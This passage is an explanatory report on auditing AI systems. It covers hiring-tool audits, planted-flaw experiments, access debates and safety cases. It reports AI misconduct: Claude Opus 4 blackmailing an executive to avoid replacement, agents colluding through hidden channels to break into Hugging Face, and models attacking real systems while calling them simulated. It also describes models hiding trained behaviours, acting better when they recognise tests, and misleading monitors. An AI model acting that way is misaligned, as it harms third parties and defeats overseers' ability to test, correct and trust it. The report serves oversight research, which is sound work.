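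Gerchick and colleagues also criticise audits that used test data instead of real applicants' records, or that combined data without a clear explanation. Combining data from different employers can hide bias, because a tool that favours men at one company and women at another may look neutral overall. This matters more for tools built on language models, because a company description substantially changed the gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave much of this to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool and interpret the evidence.

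For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different obligations. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

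Employers also have a reason not to publish unfavorable audits, because the figures could help someone sue them. In the reports from that study, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may select groups at similar rates, or employers may not have published the worse results.

The city has done little to find out which. Its consumer and worker protection agency relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know which software an employer uses or how much the employer relies on it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the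 Comptroller's recommendations.

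## What do auditors find, and how much does deeper access help?

If an auditor reports no fault in a hiring tool, the tool may be sound or the auditor may have missed something, and nobody has a list of the tool's actual faults to check against. To measure how good auditors are, researchers therefore put a known flaw into a model and see whether an auditor can find it without being told what it is. They can also count how many of the auditor's other findings are wrong.

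### A blinded test on stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used planted flaws to test GPT-6 Astra as an auditor. They trained models on records from the International Stroke Trial, which covered 19,435 patients in 36 countries. From 25 facts recorded when a patient joined the trial, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms, the models predict either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. For each outcome there was a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), a small neural network and two kinds of tree-based model. Liu and Yang made three copies of each of these eight models and gave each copy a different kind of flaw:

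- an underestimated group, in which predicted risk is too low for patients who meet two or three conditions at once
- a reversed risk factor, which lowers the predicted risk when it should raise it
- an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke

The models work in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The underestimated groups and the steps changed the log-odds by 1, which turns a risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

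GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only invent patients and see the models' predictions for them. It was asked to look for problems of these three kinds but wasn't told that any had been planted. Liu and Yang set the judging rules in advance and had a program apply them.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so this amounts to 23 of 24 models, and the true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24, but they knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

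GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. The program could check 1,089 of its 1,132 reports against the models, and 655 of those 1,089 (60%) failed. To pass, a reported step or group had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a reported reversal had to hold on average. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures into three types.

| Result of the check | Reports |
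|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: present in the model, but too small | 412 |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something real but minor. Nearly all of the 412 small effects were steps in tree-based models, whose predictions always change in steps. Their median size was 0.15, which would raise a 50% risk to 54%.

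In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was the first problem on the list. But GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, and the first item passed the check in only 6 of those 21. If one model in ten has a serious flaw, then in 100 audits the first item would be a serious flaw about 9 times and a complaint about a sound model about 79 times. Checking each first item against the model would reduce the 79 to about 23. A list from such an auditor is therefore a set of suggestions to test, and testing them is fairly easy because it takes only more queries.

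GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On average, these formulas explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9% for a standard statistical approximation, but they had a median of 128 terms. An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra picked out 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted flaws, and only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs.

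The planted flaws were large and of kinds named in the instructions, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find small or unexpected ones. Access to the weights made little difference for the two neural networks where Liu and Yang tried it. With access, the formulas explained 95.1% of the variation, compared with 94.7% without it. But these networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units, which is small enough that a few thousand queries can cover much of what they do.

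### Hidden behaviour in language models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, an exercise called an auditing game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. With only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference.

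People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was also trained not to admit it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses matched the hidden behaviour.

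| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the auditor chooses | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box and use a second model to write a wide range of prompts. They still need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, and some commercial providers don't let auditors write the opening of an answer.

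White-box tools helped with some models. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But a black-box tool that let the agent choose the opening words of many answers succeeded slightly more often, 15 times. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three or four points on average.

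One reason is that useful evidence doesn't always lead to a correct guess. A sparse autoencoder showed that one model represented the input and output formats of programming contests. The model's hidden behaviour was to write code that passed specific tests without solving the problem, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. After the attempt to make models honest, they often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

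Internal tools can also seem useful when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to follow hidden rules when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

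When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, tools that measured how strongly each fact affected the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of internal tool did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that most of the internal tools mainly detected which facts were in the prompt, rather than which ones determined the decision.

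### Are planted faults like natural ones?

How easily an auditor finds a planted behaviour depends heavily on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also used two methods to discourage confessions. Averaged over all tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training data and method and 22.2% for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports large differences in results for a tool that describes activations, even between models that showed the planted behaviour equally often.

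Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the models from *Pando* had become worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained these models to follow the same rules with a less damaging method. The more general ability a model regained, the more results tended to improve for the logit lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point towards. The tool's poor results in the original experiment may therefore have come partly from the damage to the models.

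Wang and colleagues also planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. Again, an AI auditor's success in finding these biases varied with how well the models had kept their original abilities and style.

The training used to plant a fault can also have side effects that make the fault easier to find than a natural one. Training on a narrow subject can leave a trace of that subject in a model's activations even when the model is processing unrelated text, while a fault that developed gradually over ordinary training may leave no such trace. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the tools' benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Success rates from these experiments are most useful for comparing tools on similar models, and can't be read as the chance that an audit of a commercial model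 will find its faults.

### The dispute over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see inside a model and know how its developer made it. With black-box access, an auditor can't tell whether a model is safe or a separate filter is blocking its dangerous answers. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. They can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back. Documents and training data help the auditor choose what to test and trace faults to their source.

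Internal access could also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can only try examples and report that the answers didn't change. If the user's politics couldn't be worked out from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to them. The strength of this evidence would still depend on how well the auditor's method can detect that information.

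Developers object that access could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even black-box access to work out details of a model's design, extract training data and train imitations. When Google lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

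Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to protect secrets. A developer could run the auditor's programs on its own servers, so that the weights never leave, or let auditors work in a secure room on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues accept that it is still hard to design remote access that is both flexible and secure, because some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

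Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that the same black-box test works on any system and still works after the developer changes the model, so auditors can repeat it cheaply. They also say that black-box results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the system treats auditors and users alike. Black-box tests can't show what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice. The law also limits deeper access in some places. The risk-assessment section of California's consumer privacy act, for example, doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets.

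### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues treat access as one of three resources, along with data (the number of queries) and computing power. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks to do three audit tasks, and varied all three resources together.

| | Measure a fairness gap | Detect swapped answers | Detect lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24–72 billion parameters |
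| Data | 4–100 queries per estimate | 1–1,400 queries per model | 100–3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the auditing network | 500–200,000 parameters | 500–100,000 parameters | about 1,200–30,000 parameters |

At the lowest level of access, the auditing network received only the model's answers. The next level added the score or probabilities for each answer, and further levels added hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

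The fairness gap was the difference between two groups' average predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger auditing network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. An auditor could also estimate the gap by subtracting one group's average from the other's, so the benefit of computing power may be specific to this method.

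In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, one that got the opposite answer. With answers alone, the auditing network's AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters it had, because a bare "yes" doesn't show which input produced it. Access to the score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUC on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added another 0.05.

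In the third task, language models were asked whether statements were true, and some were instructed to lie. The auditing network received the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data only partly compensated for a lack of access. The AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer.

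These detectors did much worse on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, their AUC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on others, such as falsely denying knowledge of an answer to a user with harmful intentions. For one kind of lie, it was close to 0.5 on two of the three models tested. More data often made the detectors slightly worse at catching new kinds of lie, and for some kinds, more access did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned features specific to their training examples, possibly including traces of the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for unknown kinds of lie should therefore expect an AUC closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

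The study is good evidence that the access an auditor needs depends on the question, but its figures can't be used to set the requirements for a real audit. The first two tasks used classifiers with only five inputs, trained on artificial data, and the auditing networks learned from more than a thousand similar models with known answers. No auditor of a commercial language model has a comparable collection. In the second task, the developer swapped the input but honestly handed over the activations that went with it, whereas a dishonest developer might falsify those too. Better methods might also achieve more with the same resources.

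### Giving auditors different answers

Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected an official test. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) compares this to how the operator of an AI system could deceive an auditor. An operator that recognises an auditor's account or pattern of queries can send those queries to a fairer model than the one its customers use. It could also hand over a doctored sample of its past decisions. The paper cites work showing that an operator can make such a sample look fair while keeping it statistically indistinguishable from a genuine one.

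An operator can also answer the auditor honestly and change the model later. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study what an audit can still guarantee in that case. They assume the auditor keeps a record of the answers and may repeat any question. The new model must therefore give the same answers as the old one for everyone in the audit, but its answers for everyone else can differ.

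Take a lender with 10,000 applicants in each of two groups. An auditor queries 1,000 from each group, and the model approves half of them in both. The lender then switches to a model that gives those 2,000 people the same answers, approves everyone else in group A and refuses everyone else in group B. Approval is now 95% in group A and 5% in group B, a gap of 90 percentage points. The lender could equally have created a gap of 90 points the other way, so the audit leaves a range of 180 points, or 1.8. Godinot and colleagues prove that if a model can fit any set of answers, this range is always

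range = 2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

Here the formula gives 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. It depends on how many people the auditor checks in each group, but not on which people, so no strategy for choosing them can give a better guarantee than a random sample of the same size, even one that picks each person after seeing the previous answers.

No real model can fit every possible set of answers, but large ones come close. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit any set of answers up to a certain size and still follow a chosen pattern almost everywhere else. They also tested linear models, simple neural networks and tree-based models on three datasets, with audits covering 10% of each. The audits guaranteed less for more flexible models, and for the most flexible ones the range came close to its maximum of 2 on two of the datasets.

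Despite the theorem, a random sample gives a good estimate of bias in the model that answered the queries. A second random sample would expose a later switch to a different model if the operator couldn't tell the auditor's queries from those of customers. The theorem describes the worst case. A lender that approved everyone in one group would lose money, so a real operator couldn't cheat as much as the theorem allows.

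Access to the weights would help an auditor detect a switch only if the auditor could confirm that customers' queries run on those same weights. Le Merrer and Tredan warn more generally that an operator could falsify any extra information it supplies. They want auditors to rely on as little of this information as possible and to have legal means of checking it, for example by obtaining data directly from the operator's servers.

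### Six days at OpenAI

A 2026 investigation of OpenAI shows how restricted access can be even when a company cooperates. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test but had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls their work a "third-party assessment".

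Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI, about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or what the company planned to fix.

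The investigators lacked even black-box access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't query it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. But the investigators had records that outside auditors seldom see: about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also interviewed nine researchers.

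The investigators had to request all data from OpenAI and couldn't search its systems themselves. The first batch contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After OpenAI supplied a broader set, the investigators substantially revised their report. To check whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check was sensible, but both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI.

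OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators write that they noted every removal important to their conclusions, including one of information about how the main model was trained and used. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

The three investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than they could read in six days. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often accepted the agents' own accounts of what they were doing. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

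## Can separate findings add up to a verdict of trustworthy?

An auditor of a hospital's language model might know its error rate on 1,000 letters, its scores on two bias benchmarks and the results of a search for hidden faults. The hospital wants to know whether it can use the model, but these findings come in different units and have different weaknesses, so somebody has to decide how to combine them.

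### Three lists of components

Official bodies have divided trustworthiness into components, but their lists differ. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published seven requirements in 2019, and the US standards institute NIST published seven characteristics in 2023. In 2020 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC defined trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and gave twelve examples of what that might involve.

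| | NIST | EU expert group | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | Yes, with robustness | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes, with data governance | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes, with transparency | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes, with diversity | Not among the examples |
| Human oversight | Not a separate item | Yes | Not among the examples |
| Effects on society and the environment | Not a separate item | Yes | Not among the examples |
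| Usability | Not a separate item | Not a separate item | Yes |

Improving one component can make another worse. An auditor needs records of people's race and sex to check for bias, but an organisation protects privacy best by not collecting them. Privacy can also conflict with fairness during training. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one person's record can affect a network, partly by shrinking the influence of unusual examples. Examples from small groups are often unusual. In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that the method reduced accuracy most for groups that were already badly served, such as Black people in a face-classification task.

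A single score for trustworthiness has to settle these conflicts by giving each component a weight. In this invented example, a hospital scores two models out of 100:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 | 80 |
| Fairness | 60 | 80 |
| Privacy | 70 | 75 |
| Average with equal weights | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Average with 70% on accuracy, 15% on each of the others | 82.5 | 79.3 |

If fairness and privacy share the remaining weight equally, model A ranks first whenever accuracy counts for more than about 56%. No measurement can show whether accuracy should count for that much. The ranking also depends on how a gap in error rates is converted into a fairness score. Doubling the difference between the models' fairness scores has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the weight on fairness.

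Averages also let strengths make up for a disqualifying weakness. A model that scores 100 for accuracy, 100 for fairness and 0 for privacy averages 67. The hospital could instead set a minimum score for each component, but it would have to justify every minimum, and both models might pass or both might fail.

Some components of trustworthiness, such as explainability, are hard to score at all. Adel and colleagues point out that two clinicians can receive the same explanation of a diagnosis and disagree about whether it is acceptable. A score for explainability therefore depends on who the users are and what they already know.

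### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

The validity of a composite score also depends on the construct validity of each benchmark, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as those of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

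Choosing convenient questions can narrow what a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't show how the model would handle larger numbers. The review's percentages depend partly on judgement. When second reviewers read 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

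A more direct check is whether benchmarks with the same stated purpose rank models in the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings from 48 of them, leaving out four on which the models hardly differed and four with formatting problems. Benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning agreed with each other, but two benchmarks of different abilities agreed about as well as two of the same ability. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Among bias benchmarks, for example, the correlation between two rankings was often close to zero or negative.

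Accuracy on BBQ, the bias test built on short scenes, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. When a scene gives too little information to answer the question, a model may still name someone, either because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Developers of commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. A composite score that uses BBQ accuracy to measure fairness may therefore reward reasoning ability twice.

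The design of a benchmark also affected the rankings. Race and gender bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than gender bias scores from different benchmarks. Using a language model as the grader in both benchmarks predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so choosing how to weight those two scores means deciding how cautious a model should be.

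Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things. Desai and colleagues also grouped the benchmarks by concept themselves and didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could explain much of the agreement among ability benchmarks. But if "bias" does cover several unrelated things, an average of their scores is hard to interpret.

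### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is in use. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises. Then

rate of harm in tests = a × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of tests, but never in those it recognises as tests. Its rate in the others is 5% if it recognises 80% of the tests, and 20% if it recognises 95%. An auditor who doesn't know what share the model recognises can't choose between these figures, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Recognition also weakens the evidence from tests with no failures. By the rule of three, 3,000 such tests would put the failure rate below 0.1%, but if the model recognised 2,700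 of them, only the other 300 are evidence of its behaviour in use, and the upper limit rises to 1%.

Researchers have used two methods to measure whether models recognize that they are being tested, with very different results. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Anthropic instead counted how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, according to the system card published with the model in 2025. The second method misses any recognition that the model doesn't mention.

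Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers grouped the runs by these statements afterwards, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In an experiment on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed activations linked to recognising tests, and harmful behaviour became somewhat more common. This is better evidence that recognising a test causes the change, although suppressing activations can have other effects. All these results come from models more than a year old.

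### Real systems described as a simulation

The opposite mistake occurred in cybersecurity tests of Claude models. An outside company built exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional network. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. In seven runs, four models broke into real organisations' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

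Anthropic first described three of these four incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It presented them as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

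Anthropic's researchers reran the models from various points in the transcripts after editing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

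These findings also make counts of evaluation awareness less reliable. If a model can call its surroundings a simulation while acting as if it knows they are real, an auditor can't assume its remarks about being tested reflect what it has recognised.

Anthropic had found no sign of misconduct this severe in its audits before release. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% doesn't show how often they would harm real systems.

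The UK AI Security Institute saw related behaviour in a separate test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of being tested. This matters to a buyer because only an improvement from training would carry over to actual use.

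### Arguing for one stated use

In nuclear power, railways and offshore oil, engineers don't try to reduce safety to one score. They write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It breaks the main claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. A hospital that wants a language model to draft discharge letters might argue as follows:

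1. Main claim: a serious error reaches a patient in at most 1 letter in 10,000.
2. The model makes a serious error in at most 1% of drafts. Evidence: 300 test drafts contained none.
3. The doctors who sign the letters catch at least 99% of serious errors. Evidence: they did so in a trial with planted errors.
4. Assumptions: the test drafts resemble those in daily use, and doctors check as carefully on an ordinary day as in the trial.

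The main claim follows because 1% of 1% is 1 in 10,000. But if busy doctors catch only 80% of errors, 20 letters in 10,000 could go out with a serious error. Testing the model on 3,000 drafts without finding an error would lower the limit in the second step to 0.1%, but 2 letters in 10,000 could still be wrong, which is twice the claimed limit. If the hospital is only 70% sure that its doctors check as carefully as they did in the trial, and has no other argument, the case can't justify more than 70% confidence in the main claim. The hospital would do better to measure how doctors check letters in daily work.

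Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the doctors are no worse at catching the errors the model tends to make. The same assumption matters for software that monitors AI agents. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 run in 1,000 and a monitor misses 1% of harmful runs. If the failures are independent, 1 run in 100,000 causes harm that the monitor misses. If half the harmful runs contain reasoning that also misleads the monitor, about 1 run in 2,000 does.

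Anthropic found a failure of this kind when it ran its monitors on the incident transcripts. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. They caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

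Anthropic has published arguments of this kind about its own models since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

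The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. These five carry much of the argument:

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from misalignment already known | Low |
| Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Likely |
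| Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |

The last judgement is weaker than the one above it because safeguards would offer less assurance if a model were misaligned throughout. The argument therefore depends more on the model lacking covert abilities and on Anthropic being right that no such misalignment exists.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This reason doesn't require knowing a model's aims, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever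 its aims. But it stops applying once models become capable enough to carry out such a plan.

The reviewers found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a reassuring result much less informative. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the methods give a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, a reassuring result lowers that chance only to about 16%. If they gave a reassuring result just 5% of the time when the risk was high, the chance would fall to about 1%.

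The reviewers read the internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who had only the public version would therefore have overrated this safeguard, and they still can't judge the examples for themselves. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight", and they used only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

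Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism. It listed among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. In its September account of the cybersecurity incidents, it said that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts on another part of Anthropic's case, the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 version, concludes that the evidence did not adequately support a rating of "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

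METR had much more access for the August review of automated research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR reports in the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know that evidence was withheld but have to trust METR's judgement about what it showed.

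Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, thinks judgements of this kind are a poor basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, but wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Outsiders can't check a safety case for weak assumptions if only its author and one evaluator can read it, though the case may be sound.

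### Relying on a system that nobody understands

People rely on many things they can't explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that trials had shown aspirin worked, and doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how. On this view, a hospital can justify using an opaque network for a particular purpose if careful tests and a good record in practice support that use, and the hospital limits what the network can do.

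Limits are valuable because they can work even when nobody understands the model. Anthropic believes the four cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That protection would not have depended on the models' beliefs or goals, but it required people to configure the environments correctly, which they failed to do.

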